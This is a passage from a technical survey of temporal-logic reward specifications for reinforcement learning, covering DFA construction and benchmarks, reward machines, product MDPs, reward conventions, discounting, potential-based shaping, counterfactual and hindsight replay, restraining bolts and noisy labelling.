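| ltlfsynt, best configuration | decision diagrams, on the fly | 1,374 |
| ltlfsynt, full DFA first | decision diagrams | 1,360 |
| Nike | on the fly | 1,236 |
| Lisa | compositional | 1,208 |
| Lydia | compositional, with MONA | 1,142 |
| Cynthia | on the fly | 511 |

Part of ltlfsynt's lead comes from preprocessing that the other tools lack, such as splitting a specification into independent parts. Without it, ltlfsynt's best configuration solves 1,287, and the lead over Nike falls from 138 to 51. Some of this preprocessing is useful only for synthesis, not for obtaining the DFA itself.

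Individual problems where preprocessing makes little difference give a better idea of how long the translation takes. The times below are in seconds and include solving the synthesis problem, but building the automaton takes most of the time.

| Problem | ltlfsynt, full DFA first | Lydia | Lisa | Cynthia | Nike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single counter, size 10 | 0.36 | 129 | timeout | out of memory | out of memory |
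| Double counters, size 5 | 0.44 | 52 | 65 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Nim, 4 heaps of 1 | 0.04 | 54 | 6.5 | 29 | 152 |

The growth is still exponential, but it sets in at larger sizes. For the single counter, ltlfsynt's full translation takes 13 seconds at size 14, 36 at size 15, 119 at size 16 and 468 at size 17, and it runs out of memory at size 18.

In 2026, Cao and colleagues built a separate DFA for each objective in specifications adapted from the same competition. Their synthesis methods solved a large fraction of the instances within the time limit.

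These benchmarks come from synthesis, and many are deliberately hard. Reward formulas are usually much smaller than the decision process they apply to, as Brafman and colleagues observe, so compiling and minimising them before training should take little computation. Where the full DFA is too large, the designer can use plain progression and accept some duplicate states. A third option is to use an algorithm that minimises the DFA during progression, in time quadratic in the size of the smallest DFA.

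### Why infinite traces are harder

The subset construction tracks the set of states the NFA could be in. This is enough for a finite trace, which the NFA accepts if it could be in an accepting state after reading the last instant. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace only if a single run visits accepting states infinitely often, and the set of possible current states doesn't show whether successive visits belong to the same run.

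F G c is a simple example. A Büchi automaton for it needs two states. It can stay in s₀ on any label, and on a label with c it can instead move to the accepting state s₁, where it can remain only while c stays true. If c alternates between true and false forever, the set of possible states alternates between {s₀, s₁} and {s₀}. This set contains an accepting state infinitely often, so the subset construction would accept the trace. But every run that enters s₁ fails one instant later, and the trace violates F G c.

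No deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes F G c, so algorithms for LTL need more complicated acceptance conditions and constructions. On finite traces, the subset construction works on the same two-state nondeterministic automaton. The resulting DFA accepts exactly the traces where c is true at the last instant, which is what F G c means in LTLf.

Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for both LTL and LTLf, so finite traces do not improve the worst case. De Giacomo and Vardi attribute the practical difficulty of LTL synthesis less to this complexity than to the lack of good determinisation algorithms, a problem that disappears on finite traces.

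DFAs are also easier to minimise than deterministic Büchi automata, for which no polynomial-time method is known in general. Deterministic weak automata, in which the states on any one loop are either all accepting or all rejecting, can be minimised in polynomial time, and many common LTL formulas translate to them. Duret-Lutz and colleagues (2026) count 40 such formulas in a standard catalogue of 55 specification patterns.

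## Building a reward machine from the automaton

A DFA accepts or rejects a trace, but a reinforcement learning agent needs a numerical reward after every step. A reward machine keeps the DFA's states and transitions and outputs a reward at each step. The conversion is simple, but the designer has to choose which steps to reward, and that choice can change which behaviour is best.

### From accepting states to rewards

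A simple reward machine, as Toro Icarte and colleagues define it, has a finite set of states, an initial state and a transition function, like a DFA. Instead of accepting states it has:

- a set of terminal states, possibly empty, which end the episode
- a reward function, which maps a state and a label to a number

De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, convert a DFA into such a machine. The designer gives the formula a weight w, and the machine outputs w whenever the next state is accepting and 0 otherwise. With w = 1, the coffee rule G(r → F c) becomes:

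| State | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀, nothing owed | has r but not c | q₁ | 0 |
| q₀, nothing owed | anything else | q₀ | 1 |
| q₁, coffee owed | has c | q₀ | 1 |
| q₁, coffee owed | lacks c | q₁ | 0 |

On the trace ⟨{r}, {p}, {z}, {c}, {}⟩ this machine outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 1.

The machine here is a Mealy machine because it attaches rewards to transitions, whereas a Moore machine attaches them to states. A Moore machine also has an output for its initial state, before it reads any label, so an implementation error could give the robot a reward of 1 before the episode begins. Mealy machines sometimes need fewer states. To give a reward of 1 for every delivery, a Mealy machine needs one state with two loops, but a Moore machine needs two states, one for when the last label contained c and one for when it didn't.

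Terminal states are different from accepting states. The coffee rule's initial state is accepting, but making it terminal would end every episode before the agent could act.

### More than two reward values

One formula with one weight w gives only two possible rewards, 0 and w. A reward machine can output a different value on each transition. Corazza and colleagues describe a mining task in which the agent must find equipment, dig up ore and bring it to market. Their machine gives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. In the office example, a machine could give 2 for coffee that arrives one instant after the request and 1 for coffee that arrives later. It would need three states: no request pending, a request pending since the last instant, and a request pending for longer.

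To build a reward machine from several weighted formulas, *LTL and Beyond* (2019) adds up the weights of those that the trace so far satisfies. It runs the formulas' DFAs in parallel, so n formulas whose DFAs have m₁, …, mₙ states give a machine with at most m₁ × … × mₙ states. De Giacomo and colleagues show that weighted LDLf formulas can reproduce any Moore machine with numeric outputs. For each state, they write a formula that is true of exactly the traces that lead there, and use the state's reward as the formula's weight. Using several weighted formulas can therefore overcome the two-value limit of a single one.

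Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a more general reward machine, whose output is a function of the environment's state, the action and the resulting state. Such a machine could penalize the robot for the energy it uses while a request is pending. No formula over r, c, p and z can express this penalty, because none of these propositions describes energy use.

A single formula can still give graded rewards if the machine looks at what might happen next. De Giacomo and colleagues attach four numbers to a formula, one for each of these conditions:

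- temporarily true: the trace so far satisfies it, but some continuation doesn't
- temporarily false: the trace so far violates it, but some continuation satisfies it
- permanently true: the trace and all its continuations satisfy it
- permanently false: the trace and all its continuations violate it

For the permission rule (not z) W p, "waiting" is temporarily true, "permitted" is permanently true and "violated" is permanently false. The DFA's state already determines the condition, so the graded version needs no extra states. Their examples include Cliff Walking, a standard exercise in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. They give (not cliff) U goal the values −1 while the outcome is open, +1 for success and −100 for a fall. The reward for a permanent condition repeats at every later step, so a fall contributes exactly −100 only if the episode ends there.

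*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses a reward of +1 once the task is permanently satisfied, −1 once no accepting state is reachable, and 0 otherwise. This works for tasks that the agent can finish. The coffee rule never becomes permanently true or false, so a reward machine built this way would always output 0.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* bases the reward on a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1. Its machine stores numbers in registers, such as the highest value a proposition has reached so far. The reward depends on those numbers, so it is Markovian only if the agent's state includes them. The paper's definition of the combined state lists only the environment's state and the machine's state.

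### The product MDP

Brafman and colleagues make the reward Markovian by combining the environment and the DFAs in a product MDP. For m formulas with weights w₁, …, wₘ:

- A state is a tuple (s, q₁, …, qₘ) of the environment's state and one state from each DFA.
- The actions are those of the original environment.
- The probability of moving from (s, q₁, …, qₘ) to (s′, q′₁, …, q′ₘ) is the environment's probability of moving from s to s′, provided that each q′ᵢ is the state that the i-th DFA reaches on the current label. Otherwise it is 0.
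- The reward is the sum of the weights wᵢ for which q′ᵢ is accepting.

An optimal policy for the product is also optimal in the original environment because the DFAs are deterministic. Each environment history determines one sequence of DFA states, so it corresponds to exactly one product history, with the same probability and rewards. An agent in the original environment can follow any product policy by tracking the DFA states. A product history contains the environment's history, so any environment policy, even one that depends on the whole past, can also be followed in the product. The best achievable value is therefore the same in both.

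The product is an ordinary MDP, so with discounted reward over an infinite horizon it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current tuple. The robot doesn't need to store anything else about its past to act optimally.

Implementations must choose which state's label the DFAs read after each action. In the 2018 construction, they read the label of the state in which the agent acts, so the reward for a delivery comes one action late and the DFAs never read the final state's label. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses the label of the resulting state instead. The reward then comes on time, but the DFAs skip the initial state's label. They would miss a request already waiting at the start unless they read that label before the first action.

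The 2019 paper also extends the result from planning to reinforcement learning. The learner doesn't need to know the formulas or the transition probabilities. If it observes the tuple and receives the rewards, standard algorithms such as Q-learning apply. *Do It for HER* (2026) uses the same product, with a solver to determine which propositions are true when they involve data such as numbers.

The 2019 paper also makes a stronger claim, that an agent can learn an optimal policy even if it can't see the propositions used to define its rewards. A "restraining bolt" observes these propositions, runs the DFAs on them and passes only the DFA states and rewards to the agent. The paper's argument is that the next DFA state depends only on the present DFA state and the next label. This argument needs the further assumption that, given what the agent observes and does, hidden facts don't help to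 predict the next label. For example, if the robot can't see whether the coffee machine is empty, pressing the button may have different results in situations that look identical to the robot, so its decision problem is no longer an MDP.

### Counting states

Suppose the office is a grid of 100 cells and the environment's state is just the robot's cell. Requests, permission and deliveries happen at fixed cells, so the cell determines the label. The coffee rule's DFA has two states and the permission rule's has three, which gives 100 × 2 × 3 = 600 product states. With four possible moves, a table of action values grows from 400 entries to 2,400.

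A table indexed by histories would be far larger, since there are 4²⁰ possible sequences of 20 moves, about 1.1 trillion. Some of the 600 states can't occur. For example, if the DFAs read the label of the robot's current cell, the permission DFA can't be in "waiting" while the robot is inside the restricted area.

The growth becomes a problem with many rules. Ten more rules with two-state DFAs would multiply the 600 states by 1,024, giving 614,400.

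### Minimality and compositionality

Brafman and colleagues prove that if every DFA is minimal, the DFA part of the product can't be made smaller without losing information about which formulas the trace satisfies. Any two different tuples differ in some component, say the i-th. Since the i-th DFA is minimal, some continuation of the trace leads it to accept from one of those two states and reject from the other. The tuples therefore give different results for the i-th formula, so they can't be merged.

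This makes the construction compositional. To add a rule, the designer compiles it into a DFA, minimises that DFA, and adds one component to the tuple. The existing DFAs don't change, and the enlarged product is still minimal in the same sense.

The theorem matters less if only the total reward counts. Suppose a designer gives weight 1 to both the coffee rule and its negation. Every trace satisfies exactly one of them, so the robot always receives 1. The states of the two minimal DFAs form four pairs, two of which never occur, but a machine with one state would give the same rewards.

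In *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, De Giacomo and colleagues add the outputs of the separate machines and minimise the result. The resulting machine never needs more states than the product of the DFAs, and it can need far fewer. Their example has n propositions and n formulas of weight 1, where the i-th formula is true if pᵢ is the only true proposition at instant i. The full product has on the order of n! tuples or more, and they claim that a merged machine needs only about n states.

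That figure seems too low. Once the i-th formula is true, it stays true as the trace grows, so the machine must keep giving reward for it and track how many formulas have come true. It doesn't have to track which ones, so merging still saves many states. With ten formulas, a merged Moore machine needs 67 states, whereas 2,048 combinations of DFA states can occur.

### Three reward conventions

So far the machine has paid at every step where the trace satisfies the formula. Papers use at least three conventions:

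- **Prefix reward:** the agent receives w at every step at which the trace so far satisfies the formula. Brafman and colleagues and *LTL and Beyond* use this as their basic definition.
- **Whole-trace reward:** the agent receives w once, at the end, if the completed episode satisfies the formula. Brafman and colleagues offer this as an alternative.
- **Entry reward:** the agent receives w whenever the DFA enters an accepting state by a transition that isn't a self-loop. This is the output rule for a class of machines described by Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*.

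For many tasks the choice of convention hardly matters. If the task is F c and the episode ends at the first delivery, all three conventions give a reward of w once, at the same moment. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, and in its example the task ends at that transition.

The conventions give different results for G(r → F c), which the robot can satisfy, violate and satisfy again. Suppose every episode lasts six steps, rewards are undiscounted, and the robot can trigger requests by asking people whether they want coffee. Each step produces one label, and w = 1.

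| Behaviour | Trace | Prefix | Whole-trace | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never triggers a request | {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {} | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Triggers one and serves it at the next step | {r}, {c}, {}, {}, {}, {} | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Triggers one and serves it at the last step | {r}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {c} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triggers and serves alternately | {r}, {c}, {r}, {c}, {r}, {c} | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Triggers one at the last step | {}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {r} | 5 | 0 | 0 |

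The best robot under the prefix convention never mentions coffee, while the best one under the entry convention spends the whole episode creating requests and serving them. The whole-trace convention gives both robots the same reward, whether a customer waits one step or five. All three conventions use the same DFA, so the formula alone does not determine the objective.

The prefix and entry conventions can give a violating episode a higher reward than a satisfying one. Under the prefix convention, the robot in the last row leaves a request unanswered but earns 5, while the robot that serves three customers earns 3. Under the entry convention, a robot that serves two requests and ignores a third earns 2, while a robot that does nothing satisfies the formula but earns 0.

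Xu and colleagues avoid some of this by requiring that no accepting state lie on a cycle, apart from self-loops. The machine can then enter each accepting state only once. The coffee rule's DFA breaks this condition because it can go from q₀ to q₁ and back, so the entry column applies their output rule to a DFA outside the class it was intended for.

Entry rewards also depend on which of several equivalent automata the designer uses. Suppose an unminimised DFA for the coffee rule has two equivalent copies of q₀ and alternates between them while nothing happens. None of these transitions is a self-loop, so the idle robot would receive 6 instead of 0. Minimisation merges the copies, but the minimal DFA for the permission rule still has two accepting states, "waiting" and "permitted", so the robot receives a reward for obtaining permission even though the formula was already true. Rewarding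 only moves from a rejecting state to an accepting one would prevent both problems.

A designer can instead keep the prefix convention and put the timing into the formula. For the coffee rule, this formula earns exactly the entry rewards in the table:

F(r and (not c) and ((not c) U (c and last)))

The reward formula is true when the latest label contains a delivery that fulfills an earlier, still pending request. *LTL and Beyond* uses the same idea for an agent that must bring coffee to an office. Its formula includes the clause G(coffee → G(office ↔ last)), which stops the agent from collecting a second reward by staying in the office.

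### Stop and done

A reward machine can give a whole-trace reward only if its input marks the end of the trace. Brafman and colleagues add an action "stop", whose only effect is to make a new proposition "done" true. No action is possible after that. They then replace each reward formula φ with "done ∧ φ".

Read literally, that formula is wrong. It has to be true at instant 0, so it requires the episode to be over at its first instant. No episode in which the robot does anything could earn the reward. The intended condition is:

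F(done and last) and φ

Here φ applies to the trace from the beginning, and "done" applies to its final instant.

This correction alone doesn't fix the 2018 product, whose DFAs read only states in which the agent acts. The agent never acts once "done" is true, so the DFAs never read "done". One remedy is to read the label of the resulting state, as the 2019 construction does. Another is to use the action itself, since Brafman and colleagues allow labels to include the chosen action. The formula "F(stop and last) and φ" then works without "done".

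Reading the resulting state adds an instant to the trace, which can change the truth value of φ. Suppose the robot stops after ⟨{r}, {c}⟩. Since "stop" changes only "done", the added label is {c, done} if c describes a lasting state, or {done} if c is an event that is over by then.

| Formula | ⟨{r}, {c}⟩ | {c, done} added | {done} added |
|---|---|---|---|
| X last: there are exactly two instants | true | false | false |
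| X X c: a delivery at the third instant | false | true | false |
| G(c → WX not c): never two deliveries in a row | true | false | true |
| F(c and last): the trace ends with a delivery | true | true | false |
| G(r → F c) | true | true | true |

If the extra instant repeats the last label, only formulas with X, WX or "last" can change in truth value. Repeating the final label forever turns the traces with and without the extra instant into the same infinite trace, ignoring "done". By Bauer and Haslum's result, evaluating a formula on that infinite trace agrees with LTLf whenever the formula has no next operator. If the extra instant's label contains only "done", other formulas that are sensitive to infiniteness, such as G c, can change too.

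The simplest fix is to leave the extra label out of the input to the DFA for φ. When the robot chooses "stop", the reward machine gives a reward of w if that DFA is in an accepting state. The designer can also translate φ with the rules that convert LTLf to LTL, using "done" in place of "end".

Giving the robot a stop action also changes the task. The robot can stop before anyone asks for coffee and collect the reward, because G(r → F c) is vacuously true when there has been no request. In the 2019 paper, "Done" instead marks a final configuration of the world, such as the end of a game, so the agent can't end the episode just by choosing to. If a clock ends the episode, the agent's state should include the time remaining, because the same tuple earns the reward only at the last step. With a limit of 100 steps, the 600 product states become 60,000.

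Whole-trace rewards also affect how an agent combines several goals. Suppose one formula requires the trace to end with a delivery and another requires it to end in the restricted area. The robot can collect the two rewards at different steps under the prefix convention, but under the whole-trace convention it gets both only if it is delivering coffee in the restricted area at the final instant.

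### Discounting

Discounting reduces a reward of 1 at step t to γᵗ⁻¹, so satisfying the formula later gives a smaller return, even though the formula is just as true.

Brafman and colleagues define the value of a complete trace as the undiscounted sum of the weights of the formulas it satisfies. Their stop construction therefore preserves this value only if γ = 1. With a smaller γ, every further step reduces the reward, so a robot that could satisfy the coffee rule with or without serving anyone would no longer be indifferent and would stop immediately.

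If every episode has the same length and gives reward only at the end, discounting multiplies all rewards by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of policies. If the time of the reward varies but the environment is deterministic, a one-off reward still works. Every policy that satisfies the formula gets a positive return and all others get zero, so the optimal policy satisfies the formula as early as possible, if it can be satisfied at all. Nangue Tasse and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics so that the optimal policy is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

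In a random environment, discounting can make the agent prefer speed to reliability. Suppose the task is F c, the reward is 1 for the first delivery, and the robot has one cup. A short corridor takes two steps, but the robot spills the coffee there one time in five. A long corridor takes six steps without spills.

| γ | Short corridor, 80% success | Long corridor, certain success | Better route |
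|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | short |
| 0.99 | 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.79 | 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95 | long |

The routes have equal expected return when γ⁴ = 0.8, or γ ≈ 0.946. Below that value, an agent that maximises its return will fail to deliver in a fifth of its episodes, although it could always succeed.

Discounting also affects how weights compare under the prefix convention. In an endless run, F c stays true from the first delivery onward and adds its weight to the reward at every step. A weight of 1 is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ) at the moment of delivery, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If a designer gives F c a weight of 1 and a one-off event a weight of 5, the agent will value the delivery twice as much as the event for γ = 0.9 and twenty times as much for γ = 0.99, even if the designer meant the event to matter more.

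## What happens when agents learn from these rewards

An agent with the right automaton and reward can still learn nothing, because it may never receive the reward. Suppose the office robot must get permission, later enter the restricted area, and later still deliver coffee. The formula is F(p and X F(z and X F c)). When it becomes true, the robot receives a reward of 30 and the episode ends. At first the robot moves mostly at random. If it has a one in ten chance of completing each stage after the previous one, it receives the reward in one episode out of a thousand.

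The robot learns nothing from the other 999 episodes. Q-learning, for example, estimates the future reward of each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. If every estimate starts at zero and the reward is zero, the estimates stay at zero. The robot therefore learns no more from a zero-reward episode in which it got permission and reached the restricted area than from one in which it made no progress.

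Planners have the same problem, even though they are given the transition probabilities. *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes how PROST, a leading planner at the time, looks ahead by sampling possible futures. When no sampled future contains a reward, PROST moves at random, and an early random move can make the reward unreachable.

### Shaping the reward with the automaton

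The automaton already records progress that the reward ignores. Camacho and colleagues turn this record into extra rewards:

1. For each DFA state, count the fewest transitions to an accepting state.
2. Give each state a number Φ, its potential, which rises as that distance falls.
3. Whenever the DFA moves from q to q′, add γΦ(q′) − Φ(q) to the reward.
4. When the episode ends, count the new potential as zero.

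The robot's DFA has three states before acceptance, at distances 3, 2 and 1. In this example, their potentials are 0, 10 and 20, and γ is 0.9.

| Step | What happens | Potential before → after | Task reward | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot wanders | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A guard gives permission | 0 → 10 | 0 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| 3 | The robot wanders | 10 → 10 | 0 | 9 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
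| 4 | It enters the restricted area | 10 → 20 | 0 | 18 − 10 = 8 | 8 |
| 5 | It delivers coffee | 20 → 0 | 30 | 0 − 20 = −20 | 10 |

If all Q-learning estimates are zero at step 2 and the learning rate is 0.5, the update without shaping leaves the estimate for asking the guard at 0. Shaping raises it to 0.5 × (9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 4.5, so the next time the robot is in that state, it prefers asking the guard to any action it hasn't tried.

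Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind doesn't change which policies are optimal. The discounted total in the last column is 19.683, the same as the discounted value of 30 at step 5. All the potentials cancel except the starting one, which is the same for every policy.

The fourth rule is easy to forget. If the robot runs out of time at step 5 without delivering, its last shaping reward must still be −20, which brings its discounted total to zero. If the program treats step 5 as ordinary wandering, the last shaping reward is −2 and that total is about 11.8, even though the robot failed.

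Camacho and colleagues tested shaping on a problem in which a student must pass every course without violating any prerequisites. With four years of four courses each, none of five planners succeeded in any of 30 runs without shaping, and all five succeeded in all 30 with it. In a second problem, the planner had to keep every cell of a burning 3 × 3 grid from burning for more than two turns in a row. Shaping raised a basic planner's average reward from 423 to 527, compared with 263 for doing nothing. The planners had the automaton both with and without shaping, so these gains come from shaping and not from memory. The gains may not carry over from planners to agents that learn by trial and error.

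Distance in the automaton can also be a poor measure of progress. In the coffee task of *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, a label containing both the coffee machine and the office would lead straight to acceptance. The states "no coffee yet" and "has coffee" are therefore both one transition from the goal and have equal potentials, so fetching the coffee earns the same reward as standing still, even on maps where the two places are far apart. Counting only transitions that the environment can produce would fix this. Each X in the robot's formula rules out the shortcut by requiring a later instant.

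### Replaying each step from every automaton state

Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed a different remedy, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). Because the agent simulates the automaton itself, after each real step it can work out what the automaton would have done from any other state, without acting again.

Suppose the robot hands over a cup before it has permission. The label is {c}, and in reality the automaton doesn't move. CRM stores that step once for each state the automaton could have been in:

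| Assumed state before the step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No permission yet (the real state) | no permission yet | 0 |
| Permission, but not yet in the area | permission, but not yet in the area | 0 |
| Has entered the area | accepted | 30 |

Before the robot has ever reached the final stage, it learns from the last row how to finish the task. This requires a learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can use experience the robot's current policy didn't produce.

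CRM also assumes that the environment behaves the same in every automaton state. Suppose the door to the restricted area unlocks only after the robot gets permission, and the robot can't see the lock. When the door opens in a real step, CRM would also generate an imagined step in which it opens without permission, and the robot would wrongly learn that this can happen. The problem disappears if the lock is part of the environment's state.

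CRM can't help with an event that never happens. If the robot has never delivered a cup anywhere, no replayed step contains a delivery.

### Restraining bolts

In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues ran some of the first learning experiments with LTLf and LDLf rewards. Their "restraining bolt" is named after the device that owners in *Star Wars* attach to a droid to limit what it does. In the experiments, the bolt has its own sensors and shares only automaton states and rewards with the agent.

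| Environment | The agent observes | The bolt observes | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, a video game | the paddle's position, and the ball's position and direction | which bricks remain | clear the columns of bricks from left to right |
| Sapientino, a children's game on a 5 × 7 grid | the robot's position and heading | the cell's colour, and whether the robot has just beeped | beep on two (or all three) cells of each of seven colours, in a fixed colour order |
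| Cocktail party | the robot's pose, and where the people, drinks and snacks are | who each person is, their age, and what they have received | one drink and one snack each, and no alcohol for minors |

The paper states the Breakout rule only in words. With dᵢ for "column i is gone", one of its clauses could be (not d₂) U d₁. For Sapientino it prints part of a formula. Writing aⱼ for "the robot beeps on cell j of the first colour", the printed part is a conjunction of three clauses:

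- (not beep) U (a₁ or a₂ or a₃)
- for every j, G(aⱼ → X G(not aⱼ))
- for at least one j, G(aⱼ → X((not beep) U a beep on another cell of that colour))

The third clause should force a second visit but doesn't. If the robot beeps on cell 1, takes one idle step and stops, the clause is true for j = 2 because the robot never beeped on cell 2. The software probably used a stricter condition, since the learned policy visited each colour twice.

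The agents learned with Sarsa, an algorithm related to Q-learning. In Breakout, an agent that could also shoot bricks learned the left-to-right rule on a 4 × 6 wall in a five-minute run. An agent that could only move the paddle had an hour-long run on a 4 × 5 wall. The Sapientino agents completed all 14 visits in a three-minute run and all 21 in an hour. The party robot learned its four deliveries to two people in about a minute.

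The experiments show that an agent can learn to follow a rule about things it can't see, given only the automaton's state. Breakout is the most striking case, because the agent learned even though the hidden bricks affect the ball's next bounce and the automaton's state reveals only part of their pattern. Like the robot that can't see whether the coffee machine is empty, the agent doesn't quite face an MDP.

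The experiments don't show how much each ingredient contributed, because every agent trained with both reward shaping and the automaton state. The bolt also did the shaping, by a method the paper doesn't describe. De Giacomo and colleagues chose time limits long enough for every problem to yield a compliant policy, so there is no failure rate to report. They state that the bolt doesn't guarantee compliance during or after training.

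### Hindsight replay for precise goals

*Do It for HER* addresses the case where CRM fails because the agent almost never triggers the right event by chance. In one task, a simulated car must drive through a checkpoint and then park in a particular spot at a particular angle. The formula is F(at checkpoint and X F parked), where "parked" is an inequality over the car's position and orientation with a tolerance of 0.0144. A car that drives at random will almost never satisfy this formula.

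Hindsight experience replay (HER) changes the goal after an episode ends. If the car was aiming for one spot and stopped in another, the algorithm stores a copy of the episode with the second spot as the goal, so that the copy counts as a success. A neural network that takes the goal as an input can then apply what it learned about one spot to others nearby. *Do It for HER* defines the goal as a pair of a car state and an automaton state, and applies CRM to both the original episodes and HER's copies.

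The experiments compare four versions of DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions: plain, with CRM, with HER, and with both. Each ran 20 times on every task. On the two tasks where the car only had to pass near certain points, CRM alone was about as good as the best method. When the car had to park precisely, CRM alone did worse than the versions with HER. On the hardest task, with two checkpoints in either order before parking, only the version with both learned to succeed. On a second set of tasks, which used a two-jointed robot arm, no method was clearly best. The results are presented as learning curves, without a table of final success rates.

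All four versions observed the automaton's state, so the differences between them come from replay. Plain DDPG failed completely on the harder parking tasks, so observing that state was not enough to learn them.

### Tracking every part of the formula

A DFA state summarises the whole formula, so it leaves out some detail about how the agent is satisfying it. Brindise and colleagues instead track each subformula separately, marking it true, false or open (not yet settled by the algorithm) for every instant so far. If the task is "F keyA and F keyB" and the agent has only key A, "F keyA" is marked true and "F keyB" open. They suggest rewarding an agent for producing new combinations of marks, so that it looks for different ways to do a task.

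This proposal comes with a proof that the marks are correct, but no learning experiment. Learning may be difficult because the proposed reward machine stores the current time and the marks for every past instant, so its state keeps growing during the episode and the agent will rarely see the same state twice. It would also count an old behaviour as new if the agent did it one step later. The paper describes a shorter "signature" that removes the timing by merging repeated marks. But it merges each subformula's marks separately, so it can also lose the order of events. For example, collecting key A and then key B can produce the same signature as collecting B first.

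### Learning the automaton and the labels

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) does without the formula and labelling function that the methods so far need. A neural network maps each observation to probabilities over a few symbols, and a table of adjustable numbers gives the probability of moving between machine states on each symbol. Training adjusts both to predict the rewards of recorded episodes. The agent then receives a probability for each machine state along with its ordinary observation.

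Dewidar and Umili used eight LTLf tasks on a grid, from "F a and F b" to "F(a and F b) and G(not c) and G(not d)". The agent saw either its coordinates or a 64 × 64 image. The baseline was an agent with a recurrent neural network for memory, and each method ran with five random seeds. Agents using the learned machine generally received more reward than the baseline, particularly on tasks with places to avoid. They think this is because stepping on a forbidden place brings an immediate penalty, which makes the cause easy to identify. Results changed little whether the machine was allowed 5 or 30 states, or whether the agent saw images or coordinates.

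Neither agent knew the formula, so the comparison is mainly about the form of the memory. It is imperfect because the machine also trains on predicting rewards, which an ordinary recurrent policy doesn't do. The experiments also gave the machine the correct number of symbols, five, which a designer usually wouldn't know. Nothing in the training ties a symbol to a human concept, so someone who wants to read the learned automaton must first work out what its symbols mean.

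### What a wrong label does

Suppose the robot mishears a passing remark as permission. The permission rule's automaton moves from "waiting" to "permitted", a state it can never leave, so it will still be wrong at the end of the episode even if every later label is correct. If the robot misreads its location, the next reading can correct the error. The automaton can't recover this way because it never reprocesses old labels.

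How long a labeling error affects the automaton depends on the formula. If the robot fails to detect a delivery, the coffee rule's automaton stays in "coffee owed" until the robot detects another. The automaton for F(p and X X last) records only the last three labels, so it recovers after three correct ones. An automaton that enters a sink state by mistake never recovers, and in most "do this, then that" tasks, the automaton can't return to an earlier stage after advancing by mistake.

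Even a good sensor will make such errors. If it gives a false alarm on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is 63%. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives an example with two coffee machines on a grid of 108 cells and a sensor that is right 99% of the time. Because so few cells contain a machine, a detection has only a 65% chance of being correct.

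The paper's method, Prob-IRM, therefore keeps a probability for each automaton state and updates them all at every step. After that detection, the agent's belief is 65% "has coffee" and 35% "no coffee yet". The policy takes these probabilities as input, and the agent's reward is the rise in the probability of success minus the rise in the probability of failure. Prob-IRM also learns the automaton, from traces that it samples according to the label probabilities.

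The agent's belief can also drift, because the method treats each reading as independent evidence. Even when the sensor detects nothing, each step adds about a 0.02% chance of having found coffee. After 500 steps, the total is roughly 9%, even if the agent never moved.

The experiments covered three tasks on the office grid and three in which an agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. In the main tests only the sensor for the first event was noisy (for one task, the first two). Prob-IRM had three competitors:

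- **A handcrafted machine**, with the same kind of belief, came out about equal to Prob-IRM but learned faster. Prob-IRM fell behind it on the hardest office task at the highest noise level, because of one difficult random seed.
- **A machine learner that ignores noise** did well on the office tasks with perfect labels and much worse with noisy ones. It also failed on the hardest ball task without any noise, but there it ran out of time, so that result reveals nothing about labels.
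- **A recurrent network** solved none of the office tasks reliably. It solved two of the three ball tasks, more slowly than Prob-IRM.

The comparison with the second competitor bears most directly on noise, but the noise levels are milder than they sound. "80% confidence" means that a detection is correct 80% of the time. The paper's formula implies that a coffee sensor on that grid must be right on about 99.5% of steps to reach that level.

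When all three relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM beat the handcrafted machine. The handcrafted machine could jump straight from start to finish if two of them misfired, so a false belief in success built up and ended episodes early. This belief built up more slowly in the machine Prob-IRM learned. In a more realistic test, trained classifiers supplied the labels, with average F1 scores (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) between 0.59 and 0.95 depending on the event. Both methods then learned mediocre policies.

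Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode ended in success, failure or neither. This might hold if a human supervisor reports the outcome, but not if a robot judges its own success with the same unreliable sensors.

### Memory or shaping?

The same paper provides the best evidence for separating the effect of the automaton's memory from that of shaping. Its main experiments used shaping for every agent with a machine but not for the recurrent network, so either could explain the gap between them. On the coffee task, however, the paper also ran Prob-IRM without shaping, and the agent reached nearly the same final performance but took longer. Since the recurrent network never solved that task consistently, most of the gap seems to come from the automaton's memory, with shaping mainly saving time. This evidence comes from one easy task, which was also used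 to tune the experiments' settings.

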